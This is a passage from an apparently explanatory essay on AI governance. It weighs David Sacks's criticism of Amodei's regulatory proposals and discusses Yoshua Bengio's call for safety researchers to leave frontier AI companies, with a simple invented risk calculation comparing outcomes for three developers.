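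Sacks's charge fits other parts of the plan less well. The wait would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model, which was often Anthropic. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. The charge is a good reason to examine whom each rule would burden, but a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the danger to everyone else.

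Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI, wanted employees to do more than sign letters. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October, he urged people who care about safety to quit the leading developers. In the invented example with three developers, if the careful one lost its safety staff and its risk rose from 0.1% back to 2%, the total risk would rise from 4.1% to 5.9%. But if the departures persuaded governments to impose rules that brought all three down to 1%, the total would fall to 3.0%. A large group leaving together would be more likely to persuade governments than people leaving one at a time. The signatures on the July letter suggest that such a group might exist, although signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.
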